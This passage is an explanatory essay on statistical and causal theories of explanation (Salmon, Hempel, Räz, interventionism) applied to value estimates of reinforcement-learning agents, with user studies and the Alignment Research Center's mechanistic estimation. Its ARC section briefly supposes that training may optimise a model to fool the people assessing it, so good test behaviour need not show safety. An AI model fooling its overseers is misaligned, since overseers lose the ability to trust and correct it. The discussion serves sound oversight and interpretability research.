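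That advice is good but hard to follow with a limited number of runs. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as damage, frost and high demand, would divide plan A's 1,000 runs among 1,024 possible combinations, which is less than one run for each. Even a single split makes the estimates less precise. Plan B succeeded in 80 of 100 runs with damage, a rate of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.04, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 0.72 to 0.88. The results in the table are consistent with damage making plan B somewhat worse or somewhat better.

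Simulators do have an advantage over hospitals here. Doctors can't produce 10,000 more patients with a rare strain, but engineers can run plan B another 10,000 times with the transformer damaged in every run, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.004.

More runs wouldn't show how often the transformer is really damaged, however, because the designers set the simulator to damage it 10% of the time. If the real chance of damage is d, plan A succeeds with probability 1 − d and plan B with probability 0.80 whatever d is, so plan A is better only if d is below 0.20. After a storm that hit the substation directly, d could well be higher than that. Plan A would then be the worse choice even before any inspection, despite its higher success rate in the simulator. The original gap of six standard errors between the plans doesn't rule this out, because standard errors measure only the random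 variation in drawing runs from a mixture that the designers had already chosen.

### Räz's theorem and exact values

A theorem shows that learned value estimates are close to Salmon's account, even though nobody sorts runs as they would for a tally. Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, proved that homogeneous partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics, a standard tool of statistical inference.

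A statistic is any summary of data. It is sufficient for an unknown quantity if, given the summary, the rest of the data provides no more information about that quantity. For example, the number of heads in 100 independent tosses is sufficient for estimating a coin's bias, because the order of the heads and tails adds no information. The complete list of tosses is also sufficient, but it includes the unneeded order. A minimal sufficient statistic discards as much as possible while remaining sufficient.

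Salmon's two conditions on a partition correspond to the two parts of the statistical definition. Here the data are everything recorded about a situation, and the unknown is whether the restart will succeed. A partition summarizes the data by replacing the full description of a situation with the name of its cell. If every cell is homogeneous, no other recorded detail changes the probability of success, so the summary is sufficient. If no two cells have the same probability, merging any of them would lose information about success, so the summary is minimal.

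Räz used the theorem to connect Salmon's account with neural networks, by way of a theory called the Information Bottleneck. According to this theory, a deep network implicitly solves a problem that generalises the search for a minimal sufficient statistic. If X is the input, Y is what the network has to predict and T is its internal summary of the input, the problem is to minimise

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

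where I measures how much information one quantity carries about another, and β sets how much predictive information is worth compared with compression. So the network should forget whatever about X doesn't help with Y. Räz describes the resulting kind of explanation as mathematical and "subcausal". Whether a particular trained network has found a good solution is a separate matter.

For an exact value function the consequence is easy to derive. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no discounting, the value of a situation s under a policy π is the probability of success from it:

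$$v^{\pi}(s) = P(\text{success} \mid s, \pi)$$

If we group situations by value, two situations fall in the same group exactly when they have the same probability of success. No recorded detail can then split a group in a relevant way. The groups are therefore the cells of the homogeneous partition, and the value is a minimal sufficient statistic for success.

An exact value thus places a situation in its cell and gives the probability there, but it doesn't show what puts the situation in that cell. In Salmon's examples the cells have informative descriptions, such as "table salt" or "uranium-238". Here the only description is "situations that succeed with probability 0.8", and citing a restart's membership in that cell explains little about why it had a 0.8 chance. If the value of plan A drops from 1 to 0, the operators know that something is badly wrong, but they don't know that it is the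 transformer.

Two qualifications apply even to exact values. First, they are exact only relative to what the system records. If it describes the grid without mentioning the transformer, and damage occurs 10% of the time, the exact value of plan A is 0.90. This is a correct average over a class that someone with better records could split. Second, the argument needs an outcome that is always 0 or 1. On a scale like the one Dolatyabi and colleagues used, a value of 40 might mean a certain 40 or an even chance of 0 and 80, which belong in different cells.

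It is also unclear whether the number or the transformer belongs in the explanation. Salmon had a rule for removing mere symptoms from explanations. A falling barometer makes a storm more likely, but for someone who already knows that the air pressure has dropped over a wide area, the barometer reading doesn't change the storm's probability any further. The drop in pressure "screens off" the barometer, so the rule removes the barometer from the explanation. The barometer doesn't screen off the pressure, because barometers can be faulty.

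Across all 2,000 restarts, the value screens off the transformer's condition. If we know that a restart had an exact value of 1, learning that the transformer was sound doesn't change the probability of success. If we know only that the transformer was sound, that probability is 0.90, and learning the value still changes it because the value distinguishes between the two plans. Taken literally, the rule therefore removes the transformer from the explanation and keeps the value, although anyone who wants to know why the restart worked needs to hear about the transformer rather than the value.

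Salmon suggested a test that could help with such cases, imagining a change to one thing while the other is left alone. Changing the number on the screen to 1 wouldn't fix the transformer. But this test requires knowing what causes what, which the statistics alone don't show. Salmon himself had misgivings about this in 1971, and he later turned to causal explanation.

### Two situations with the same value

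Two towns might both restart their grids with plan B. In the first, the plan relies on an old generator that starts four times out of five. In the second, the generator is new and reliable, but a faulty relay cuts the power one time in five. The value is 0.8 in both towns, so their restarts share a cell. If both restarts fail, an explanation that stops at this cell doesn't distinguish the two failures, although the first town needs a mechanic to fix its generator and the second needs a new relay.

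King (1976), in *Statistical relevance and explanatory classification*, made a general objection of this kind against both Hempel and Salmon. King argued that an explanatory classification has to give at least a partial account of a thing's nature, which generally takes more than forming correct expectations does. The two towns warrant exactly the same expectations.

A defender of Salmon's account has a good reply in this case. Whether the generator starts is settled before the restart ends, and it divides the first town's restarts into successes and failures. The relay does the same in the second town. The 0.8 cell was therefore never homogeneous, and a complete partition would include the generator in one town and the relay in the other. On this reply, the mistake was to calculate the probability too early and treat it as the whole explanation.

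The reply doesn't work if the chances are irreducible. Suppose two radioactive elements had exactly the same half-life. Salmon's account would put their atoms in one cell, and it could no longer cite which element a decaying atom belonged to. He could avoid this by allowing cells with equal probabilities, but then the account would again count vitamin C as explanatory, because colds treated with it and colds treated without it also have equal probabilities of recovery. This counts against the model, because some differences between equally probable cases matter to an explanation and others don't, and we can't distinguish them by their probabilities.

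It counts more heavily against the number, 0.8. On Salmon's account, even a merged cell has a description, in this case "the generator is old or the relay is faulty", and a repair crew could start with that description but not with the number.

### Factors that nobody has found

Nobody knew that the transformer mattered until an engineer sorted the runs by damage. There may always be another relevant factor that nobody has found, so it can seem that nobody is ever entitled to call a statistical explanation complete.

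Salmon admitted that people often don't know whether a class is homogeneous. Doctors may suspect that something determines which infections respond to penicillin without knowing what it is. He called such a class "epistemically" homogeneous, meaning that nobody knows how to split it. Sometimes people know what would split a class but can't use it, as with the exact motion of a tossed coin, and he called that kind of class "practically" homogeneous. Operators who have no time to inspect the transformer are in this position.

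Salmon thought that a correct explanation requires a class that really is homogeneous, just as a correct argument requires premises that really are true. People can be wrong about either. He let readers who found this too strict settle for epistemic homogeneity, and he didn't think that anything fundamental depended on the choice. His view answers the objection by showing how an explanation could be complete even if nobody can be sure that it is, but it gives little help to an overseer who has to decide tonight.

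"Really homogeneous" is also hard to define. Salmon returned to the problem in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes* (1977). For any record of runs, some list of run numbers picks out exactly the successes. If every selection counts as a factor, whether or not anyone could state a rule for it, then no class that mixes successes and failures is homogeneous, which makes the idea trivial. If a selection counts only when someone could state a rule for it, then homogeneity depends on the language used to state the rules. Salmon wanted to avoid both results because he hoped to refute Hempel's claim that statistical explanation is relative to what people know.

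Joseph Hanna raised another difficulty in *Objective Homogeneity Relativized*. If the world is deterministic, the only homogeneous classes are those in which the outcome always or never happens, so the concept of homogeneity becomes trivial. In *Comments on 'Hempel's Ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, Salmon (1974) had found a similar problem in Hempel's account, which implies that statistical explanations are defective deductive ones. For his own account, Salmon could point to radioactive decay as a case of real chance.

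A simulated grid usually involves no real chance. Most simulators draw their random conditions from a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a fixed sequence. If everything else is fixed, the seed determines whether a run of plan B succeeds. Among runs with the same seed, the success rate would be 0 or 1, not 0.80. By the strict standard, then, plan B's runs are not homogeneous, and neither is any other class of runs from such a simulator with a success rate between 0 and 1.

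The operators have no reason to care about the simulator's seed, because the real grid has no seed. The explanation should use factors that the real grid shares with the simulator and that someone could check before the decision. This makes the explanation relative to what the operators can find out, which is closer to Hempel's view than Salmon would have liked. It is still more demanding than Hempel's own requirement, which concerns only what people already accept. For example, the condition of a transformer at a substation belongs in the explanation if someone could have inspected it before the decision, even if nobody did.

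## The view that the expected outcome is the system's reason

The operators also wanted to know why the system chose plan A. Value estimates are much more plausible as an explanation of that choice than of a successful restart. If the system estimates how each plan will turn out and takes the plan with the highest estimate, it chose plan A because of the outcome it predicted. People often explain their own choices this way, as when someone says she took an umbrella because she expected rain.

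As in Hempel's model, the selection rule and the two estimates, 0.90 and 0.80, entail the recommendation. Unlike vitamin C, the estimates also make a difference to the result. If an engineer had swapped them just before the choice, the system would have recommended plan B. Citing the estimates therefore identifies a cause of the recommendation and also gives evidence that the plan is good.

An estimate can explain a choice even if it is inaccurate. If a mistaken forecast leads someone to take an umbrella, the forecast still explains why they took it. If plan A would fail half the time, the estimate of 0.90 is a bad reason to approve it but still the right explanation of why the system chose it. After an accident, investigators can use the estimates to locate the fault. If the bad plan had the highest estimate, they should examine whatever produced that estimate. If another plan had a higher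 estimate, the fault lies in the selection rule or in the software that carries it out.

All of this assumes that the system takes the plan with the highest estimate, and many systems don't choose that way.

### Selection rules and what they entail

The deduction works best for a system that always chooses the action with the highest value estimate. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a game-playing agent of this type. In each situation s, the agent calculated a Q-value, Q(s, a), for each possible attack a, which is an estimate of the value of taking that action in that situation. It then made the attack with the highest Q-value, so the Q-values and this rule determined every move.

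Some systems choose partly at random. The simulated robot that Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, trained to find its way between rooms used a rule called softmax, which makes better actions more likely without guaranteeing them:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over all the available actions, and τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Cruz and colleagues set τ to 0.25. At that temperature, a system with estimates of 0.90 and 0.80 would choose plan A only about 60% of the time, compared with about 98% at 0.025. At the higher temperature, the estimates no longer entail the choice. Hempel would probably have found a probability of 60% too low to explain the choice. Salmon would have accepted the explanation, but he would have had to accept the same one if the system had picked plan B.

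Go programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo raise a different difficulty. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. To decide which branch to extend next, AlphaGo's search combines a move's average result so far, a neural network's initial rating of the move, and a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. The search visits promising moves more often. When it ends, the program plays the most-visited move rather than the one with the highest win rate, because a high win rate from a few visits may be due to chance.

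Suppose the search visited one move 6,000 times, with a win rate of 0.58, and another move 40 times, with a win rate of 0.61. The program plays the first move because it chooses only by visit count. An overseer who saw only the win rates would think it had made a mistake. The win rates are still part of the explanation, because they helped to direct the visits.

A chatbot can also write sixteen answers, score them with a reward model, and send the user the highest-scoring one. The scores determine which answer the user gets, but they don't explain why the chatbot wrote those sixteen. If none of them told a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, the reward model had no such answer to score, and the winning score wouldn't show that anything was missing. Similarly, the estimates in the grid example explain why the system recommended A rather than B. But if some plan C would have succeeded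 99 times in 100, the operators would want to know why the system never considered it, and the estimates don't explain that.

### Systems that compute no score when they act

Many chatbots trained with rewards write their answers using only their weights, without a reward model. During training, developers scored the chatbot's answers and adjusted those weights so that high-scoring answers became more likely. Someone could run the reward model on a finished answer and get a score of 5, but that score didn't exist when the chatbot wrote the answer, so it can't have caused the answer.

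A defender of the view can correctly reply that scores shaped the model, even if this particular score didn't. Similarly, years of tips may explain why a waiter is polite, even if he isn't thinking about money when he greets a customer. But the scores that explain the chatbot's habits are the many it received in training, mostly for other answers. The score of 5 is new evidence about one answer. It may conflict with the training, since a model can learn habits that its reward model would score badly in an unfamiliar situation.

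Other systems have a value estimate available but don't use it to choose actions. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) tested explanations of a small grid-world agent whose network had two output branches. One branch, the actor, gave the probability of each action, and the other, the critic, estimated the return. The critic's estimates helped to train the actor, but removing the critic after training would not have changed the agent's moves. The power-restoration agents of Dolatyabi and colleagues are also actor-critic systems. Displaying the critic's estimate beside such an agent's action wrongly suggests that the agent used the estimate to choose the action.

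The estimate will often agree with the action anyway, because both came from the same training. To find out whether they depend on the same things, an overseer could use the method of Beechey and Şimşek, which hides some features of a situation, such as the transformer reading, and measures what changes. If C is the set of features left visible, their measures for the agent's behaviour and for the prediction of its return are

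$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(S,a) \mid S^C = s^C\right], \qquad \hat{v}_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{v}(S) \mid S^C = s^C\right]$$

The first is the average probability of taking action a across all situations that match the current one on the visible features. The second is the average predicted return across the same situations. Beechey and Şimşek then divide the credit for each change among the features. For example, an agent's critic might lower its estimate from 1 to 0 when the transformer is damaged, while its actor recommends plan A regardless. If no other feature matters, the transformer reading gets all the credit for the prediction and none for the behaviour. Operators who saw only the result for the prediction would wrongly conclude that the system takes the damage into account when it chooses.

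### Explaining a move by the win it leads to

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) defended the bolder claim that when a player is far above human level, the outcome is the only explanation of its moves that people can use. He wrote it during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, after the program had won the first two games.

People used to explain the moves of early chess programs by their quirks, such as a tendency to move the queen a lot. Yudkowsky argued that this stopped working as the programs improved. He imagined a time machine that outputs a move that will in fact lead to a win. A human master should make the same guesses about a modern chess program's next move as about the time machine's. If she could predict a systematic difference between them, she would have found a weakness in the program, which by assumption no human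 can do. On this argument, the only explanation left is that the program made the move because it "leads to a future win".

Yudkowsky accepted that an ordinary computation, not the future win, caused the move. He argued that people who rely on their own intelligence can't use facts about that computation to improve their predictions.

Knowing what a program maximises can correct mistakes about its choices. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, so a win by half a point was as good as a win by twenty. Professionals watching the early games expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory, so they took some of its moves for errors. Yudkowsky suspected that the program had been pulling ahead all along in games that looked even. Someone who knew its objective had good reason to question the professionals' judgment.

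Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game after playing strangely. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the way it lost had "at least partially invalidated" what he had written. He now thought the program was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that its habit of playing close-looking games might be a quirk of its search algorithm, the kind of explanation he had ruled out. He still thought the argument held for chess, where programs had been far stronger than people for years. Researchers have since found exploitable flaws in much stronger Go programs.

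The lost game shows the difference between two explanations that are easy to confuse. If a move loses, the program can't have played it because it leads to a win, but it can have played it because it estimated that the move would probably win. The deduction supports this second explanation. Before the game is over, the first explanation fits every move the program might make, and someone who can't tell which move wins can't use it to predict which one the program will play. Yudkowsky accepted this last point, since anyone who could always predict the program's moves could play as well as it does.

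The assumption that no human can find a systematic weakness is the biggest problem for overseers, because finding weaknesses is a large part of their job. They also don't have to rely on unaided judgment, since they can search the same position with another program.

### Turning values into probabilities of success

A more basic problem with value estimates is that they may mean nothing to ordinary users. Cruz and colleagues give the example of a robot that goes left because going left has a Q-value of −0.181. They proposed giving users a probability of success instead and developed three ways to calculate it. They tested all three on a simulated humanoid robot that had to get from the first of six rooms to a table in the last. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving through an exit on the way, which ended the attempt.

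The memory-based method keeps a record of every action the robot takes and calculates

$$P_s = \frac{T_s}{T_t}$$

T_t is the number of times the robot has taken a given action in a given room, and T_s is how many of those times were part of an attempt that reached the table. Dividing T_s by T_t gives an observed success rate. After 50 practice attempts, the rates in the first room were about 70% for going right, 64% for staying put and 48% for going left. These rates include the robot's earliest attempts, when it often left through an exit by mistake, so they can understate how well it would do now. The record also keeps growing, which makes the method impractical for large problems.

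The learning-based method avoids the record by updating an estimate, the P-value, after every step:

$$P(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow P(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\varphi_{t+1} + P(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - P(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The success flag φ is 1 if the step completes the task and 0 otherwise, and α sets how far each step moves the estimate. Suppose going right has a P-value of 0.5 and takes the robot to a room where its next action has a P-value of 0.8. With α at 0.3, as in the experiment, the estimate rises by 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5), to 0.59. The robot learned its Q-values in the same way, except that it used rewards instead of success flags and discounted later rewards by a factor γ of 0.9 per step.

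The introspection-based method requires no extra learning. It starts from the idea that if the robot is n steps from a final reward R, its Q-value should be about R × γⁿ. Solving for n gives an estimated distance to the reward, which Cruz and colleagues then convert into a probability:

$$n \approx \log_\gamma \frac{Q(s,a)}{R}, \qquad \hat{P}_s \approx (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R} + 1\right)$$

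Here σ measures how often the robot's moves go astray, and the method sets any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. When R is 1 and σ is 0, a Q-value of 0.621 corresponds to a distance of about 4.5 steps and a probability of 89.7%.

The introspection-based figure, which a formula computes from the Q-value, isn't really a probability of success. A robot that is certain to reach the table but needs 20 steps to get there has a Q-value of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the formula gives it a 54% chance. Cruz and colleagues found that the introspection-based figures were close to the memory-based ones, with a mean squared error below 0.01, but they had chosen the shape of the formula to fit the results of the other two methods. They also applied it to a simulated robot arm that sorted six objects and got a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object first and 38% for moving left. They had no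 memory-based figures for the arm to compare these with. The formula also assumes a single reward at the end, while the arm earned rewards for individual objects along the way.

The P-value is a better estimate of the probability of success, but it may not reflect the robot's reason for its choice. As Cruz and colleagues say, the Q-values drive the robot's choices and the P-values are only for explaining them. The two can disagree. For example, a two-step route might succeed 95% of the time and otherwise end at an exit, while a ten-step route always succeeds. Discounting at 0.9 per step gives the short route a value of about 0.73 and the long one about 0.35. A robot that chooses the highest Q-value will take the short route, and telling its user that it did so "because it has a 95% chance of success" would be misleading, since the long route had a 100% chance. The introspection-based figure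 would at least rank the routes as the robot did, because it rises with the Q-value, but it may not be a probability.

### What users thought of the probabilities

User studies of such explanations are fairly uncommon. Of the 238 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents that Saulières examined, only 55 included one.

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They analysed the answers of 183, excluding the rest for finishing suspiciously fast. Each participant saw pictures or videos of eight robot actions on a small island, in the six rooms, at the sorting table, and in a version of the rooms with a real robot. After each action, participants read a question, such as why the robot had moved east, and a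 randomly chosen answer that cited either a Q-value of −0.411 or a "65.6% probability of reaching the green position". They rated how useful the explanation was from 0 to 10.

The 84 participants who said they had little expertise in machine learning rated the Q-value answers 1.94 on average and the probability answers 7.56. The 22 who claimed high expertise rated the Q-value answers 7.33 and the probability answers 8.36. The non-experts also slightly preferred answers that compared the robot's action with an alternative, rating comparisons of probabilities 7.88 and single probabilities 7.25.

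That is a very large difference among the non-experts and is unlikely to be due to chance, though the published significance tests compare each type of answer with the midpoint of 5, not with the other type. The comparison was also uneven, because a number like −0.411 means nothing to most people. And the trial measured how useful people thought the explanations were, not whether they understood the robot. Nobody had to predict what the robot would do next or spot a case in which it was about to fail. Cruz and colleagues left tests of comprehension and trust for later work.

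One pair of answers shows how little a high rating might mean. In the simulated rooms, the robot moved right from the starting position, supposedly because this gave it an 89.7% chance of reaching the table. In the real version of the same task, the robot moved left from the start, and the probabilities in the answer were 95.8% for left and the same 89.7% for right. If both figures also applied in the simulation, the robot had moved in the less promising direction there, but participants had no way to learn this from the 89.7% alone. They also couldn't tell whether a probability had influenced the robot's choice or someone had calculated it afterwards.

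### Splitting a value by type of reward

Reward decomposition gives people more information without leaving the deduction behind. It replaces a single value with several, one for each type of reward the system expects, so that

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

where c runs over the types of reward. If the system takes the action with the highest total, the parts entail the choice just as the total did. Saulières found ten works that explain an action by the reward the agent expects, and eight of them use this method.

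Suppose the grid system's values break down as follows:

| Type of reward | Plan A | Plan B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital power | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Other customers | 25 | 24 | +1 |
| Voltage breaches | −12 | −6 | −6 |
| Total | 43 | 38 | +5 |

An operator can tell from 43 and 38 alone which plan the system will recommend. With the whole table, she can also see that the system accepts more voltage breaches in return for more power to the hospital. If she knows that the hospital's own generators will last until morning, she has grounds to disagree with that trade and reject plan A. Researchers call the last column a reward difference explanation. When there are dozens of reward types, they can shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the hospital is enough, because its advantage is 10 and the disadvantages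 add up to 6.

The parts belong to the system's reason only if the system adds them up to make its choice. Anderson and colleagues built their agent to do this. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it chose which quarter of a map to attack, and it had a separate neural network for each of six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one.

The researchers then tested whether seeing the expected reward broken down by type helped 124 people understand the agent's decisions. None of the participants had studied AI or majored in computer science. One group saw only the game and the score. A second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's value estimates. A third saw bars showing the expected reward of each type, and a fourth saw both maps and bars. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the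 agent's attack before seeing it and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

Only the group with both kinds of display described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. Taken together, the two groups that saw reward bars also did better than the two that didn't. The bars showed, as a total would not have, that the agent had learned to expect heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned its values while some of its attacks were still random, including some on its own side, and the values still reflected those attacks after they had stopped. Eight participants noticed this faulty "paranoia", and all of them had seen the reward bars.

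Only eight of the roughly sixty people who saw the bars found a fault in the agent's estimates, but finding such faults is what an overseer would hope to do.

The accuracy of participants' predictions varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. At one decision, 77% of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack a tank that was threatening a friend. Of the 19 people who got it right, about two-thirds had seen reward bars. At another, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong, apparently because the choice depended on the agent's own health, which the bars didn't show. At three decisions, the people with both displays did worst and the people with no explanation did best. Some of those with both displays complained that they couldn't work out which information mattered, and as a group they ran out of time more often than the other three groups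 combined.

### Numbers and words as guides to the next move

Alabdulkarim and colleagues compared value estimates with explanations in words. Their agent had to cross a grid to reach a green square while avoiding dangerous shapes, and 81 participants had to predict which way it would go without being told which shapes were dangerous. The researchers rigged the first prediction so that everyone got it wrong, and counted only the next two. After each prediction, one group saw the average values of the two routes, such as 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. Another group saw a heatmap of values across the grid, and a third saw no explanation. The fourth read, for example, that going down would take the agent through regions influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles and that going up felt safer.

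Of the 21 people who read the sentences, 18 got both predictions right, compared with 14 of the 21 who saw average values, 12 of the 19 who saw the heatmap and 11 of the 20 who saw no explanation. Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was statistically significant. The groups were too small to show whether the sentences are better than the numbers, or the numbers better than nothing. The sentences probably help because someone who learns that blue obstacles are dangerous can apply this to a new map, whereas 9.84 and 9.66 apply only to the two routes on the old one.

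To produce the sentences, the researchers trained an additional model for each source of reward to learn how strongly that source affected different parts of the grid. The agent didn't use these models to choose its actions, so a sentence based on them can be true only if the agent learned much the same thing from the same rewards. The researchers checked this by combining the models' outputs to predict the agent's actions. The predictions were right between 72% and 76% of the time, rising to 83% in situations where at least one source of reward had a strong influence. When the models' prediction was wrong, a clear, helpful-sounding sentence could give a reason that wasn't the agent's.

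## The view that only causes and mechanisms explain

Whether a stated reason was really the agent's is a question about causes, and Salmon came to think that statistics alone can't answer such questions. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock recounts that by 1984 Salmon had given up the idea that statistical relevance is enough for an explanation. Hempel had summed up his theory by saying that science explains phenomena by showing "that they fit into a nomic nexus", meaning a network of laws. Salmon wanted science to show instead "how they fit into a causal nexus".

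His difficulty was that different causes can leave exactly the same statistics behind.

### An alarm before the failure

Suppose an alarm often sounds shortly before a restart fails. A log of 1,000 restarts also records whether a certain circuit breaker opened:

| Breaker | Alarm | Restarts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | Sounded | 180 | 144 | 80% |
| Opened | Silent | 20 | 16 | 80% |
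| Stayed closed | Sounded | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Stayed closed | Silent | 760 | 76 | 10% |

With the alarm, 148 of 220 restarts failed (67%), compared with 92 of 780 (12%) without it. The alarm is therefore statistically relevant to failure.

Two control rooms could have this same log. In the first, a worn spring opens the breaker, and the open breaker sets off the alarm and usually ruins the restart. In the second, a bad sensor keeps setting off the alarm, which opens the breaker as a safety measure, and the open breaker usually ruins the restart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that a common cause with two effects implies the same relevance relations as a chain in which one thing causes the next. Timestamps would help only if they were precise enough to show whether the alarm sounded or the breaker opened first.

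Disconnecting the alarm would change nothing in the first room, where about 240 restarts in 1,000 would still fail. In the second room it would roughly halve the failures, to about 118. Salmon's old rule for removing mere symptoms drops the alarm from the explanation in both rooms, because once we know whether the breaker opened, the alarm makes no further difference to the failure rate. The rule doesn't help here, since the operators in the second room need to fix the alarm.

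Salmon's later account starts from causal processes and interactions instead. A causal process can carry a mark. If someone scuffs a baseball, the scuff travels with the ball, but if someone distorts a moving shadow at one point, the distortion doesn't travel with the shadow. In an interaction, two processes meet and both change, as when two cars collide. On this account, we explain an event by tracing the processes and interactions that led to it. Woodward, in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, describes this as a two-stage process. A table like the one above is evidence used in the first stage. Only the second stage, a causal account of why the table looks as it does, explains anything.

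### Changing one thing on purpose

Woodward and Hitchcock developed a less demanding causal theory called interventionism. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, summarizes its basic idea as the view that a causal explanation specifies how the outcome would have differed if an intervention had altered some factor. The explanation doesn't have to trace every step between the factor and the outcome, but the intervention must affect the outcome only through that factor. Cutting the wire to the alarm is a fair test of whether the alarm matters, but replacing the alarm and the breaker together is not, because the new breaker could also change the outcome.

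If F is a failed restart, the difference between the log and the test is

$$P(F \mid \text{no alarm}) \approx 0.12 \text{ in both rooms}$$

$$P(F \mid do(\text{no alarm})) \approx 0.24 \text{ in the first room, } 0.12 \text{ in the second}$$

The first line covers restarts in which the alarm happened to stay silent, and the second covers restarts in which someone silenced it.

By this test, the simulated restarts of plans A and B are much better than an ordinary log. The engineers set the plan themselves and left everything else to the same random conditions, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.80 is an experimental result. It shows that choosing A over B raises the chance of success in the simulator. An interventionist can accept that as a causal explanation, though a shallow one, because it covers what would happen if the operators changed the plan but not if they changed a relay. From the 0.90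 alone, we couldn't work out even the effect of changing the plan. Salmon would still have wanted to know what the current does between the first switch and the last.

### What satisfies people

In his survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017, published in a journal in 2019), Tim Miller asked what people want from explanations. He drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and one of his four main findings was that "probabilities probably don't matter". He accepted that a good explanation should be true and likely, but claimed that citing a probability is less effective than citing a cause, and that a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless it comes with a causal explanation of why it holds. On this view, "plan A works nine times out of ten" needs an addition such as "because it sends the power through a transformer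 that is usually sound".

Non-experts in the robot study by Cruz and colleagues rated probabilities highly, but this doesn't contradict Miller, because the study didn't offer them a cause. Alabdulkarim and colleagues came closer to a fair test by comparing average values with sentences about dangerous obstacles. The sentences did slightly better, as Miller would expect, but the result was inconclusive.

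Satisfaction is also a weak standard for an overseer, because a false cause can be as satisfying as a true one. Miller also found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a very large number, and their biases affect the choice, which makes satisfaction an even weaker standard.

### Inferring that a reason exists

The most ambitious current version of the causal view comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. Its researchers are much more concerned with estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic than with satisfying people. They imagine a detector that gives each output a 1 if it is catastrophic and a 0 if it isn't, so the average over all inputs is the probability of a catastrophe. That average has the same form as a success rate, and the obvious way to estimate it is to try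 many random inputs.

The Alignment Research Center's 2025 essay *Competing with sampling* argues that sampling methods only "infer the existence of a reason without learning anything about the reason". A mechanistic estimate, by contrast, comes from working out how the network's structure produces the average.

One of its examples makes the contrast very sharp. A network takes a string of n bits and outputs a number. A rough analysis of the network suggests that its average output is 0, and otherwise reveals nothing about its structure. Someone then runs it on a hundred inputs and gets a 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average is 1. The mechanistic estimate is

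$$\frac{100 \times 1 + (2^n - 100) \times 0}{2^n} = \frac{100}{2^n}$$

The hundred tested inputs each contribute a 1. The analysis doesn't connect them to the untested inputs, so those keep the original guess of 0. With 30-bit inputs, the estimate is about one in ten million.

As a guess about the network, 100/2ⁿ looks perverse. If the hundred inputs were a random draw and the network output 1 for only 90% of all inputs, a hundred 1s in a row would turn up about once in 38,000 attempts, so the sampling answer is almost certainly nearer the truth. The Center agrees that random samples are usually representative, but holds that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why, and a mechanistic estimator shouldn't output 1 until someone supplies that explanation. The figure 100/2ⁿ is better understood as a measure of how little anyone has explained so far.

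Applied to the grid, the same reasoning would put plan A's success rate near zero even after it had succeeded 900 times in 1,000, and operators would be foolish to believe that. A later essay, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives a reason for treating the grid and the AI system differently. Training has optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature to do so. By this argument, engineers can learn from records how often storms damage transformers, but they can't infer in the same way that a controller is safe because it behaved well in 1,000 tests.

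A second example shows what structure can buy. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. Then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Estimating this by waiting for a catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸ samples, which is infeasible. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three conditions separately, with about a million samples for each.

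Three million is a rough figure. In a million samples, each condition would appear about once on average, and often not at all. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take about 300 million samples, which is still practical. The assumption of independence matters far more. If one flood can cause all three conditions together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Three million samples of the separate conditions wouldn't reveal this mistake, so the whole advantage depends on understanding the structure correctly.

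### The matching sampling principle

The Center conjectures that a mechanistic method can always estimate a network's average output at least about as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. Under this conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, every type of network has such a method, which needs a suitable explanation of the particular network.

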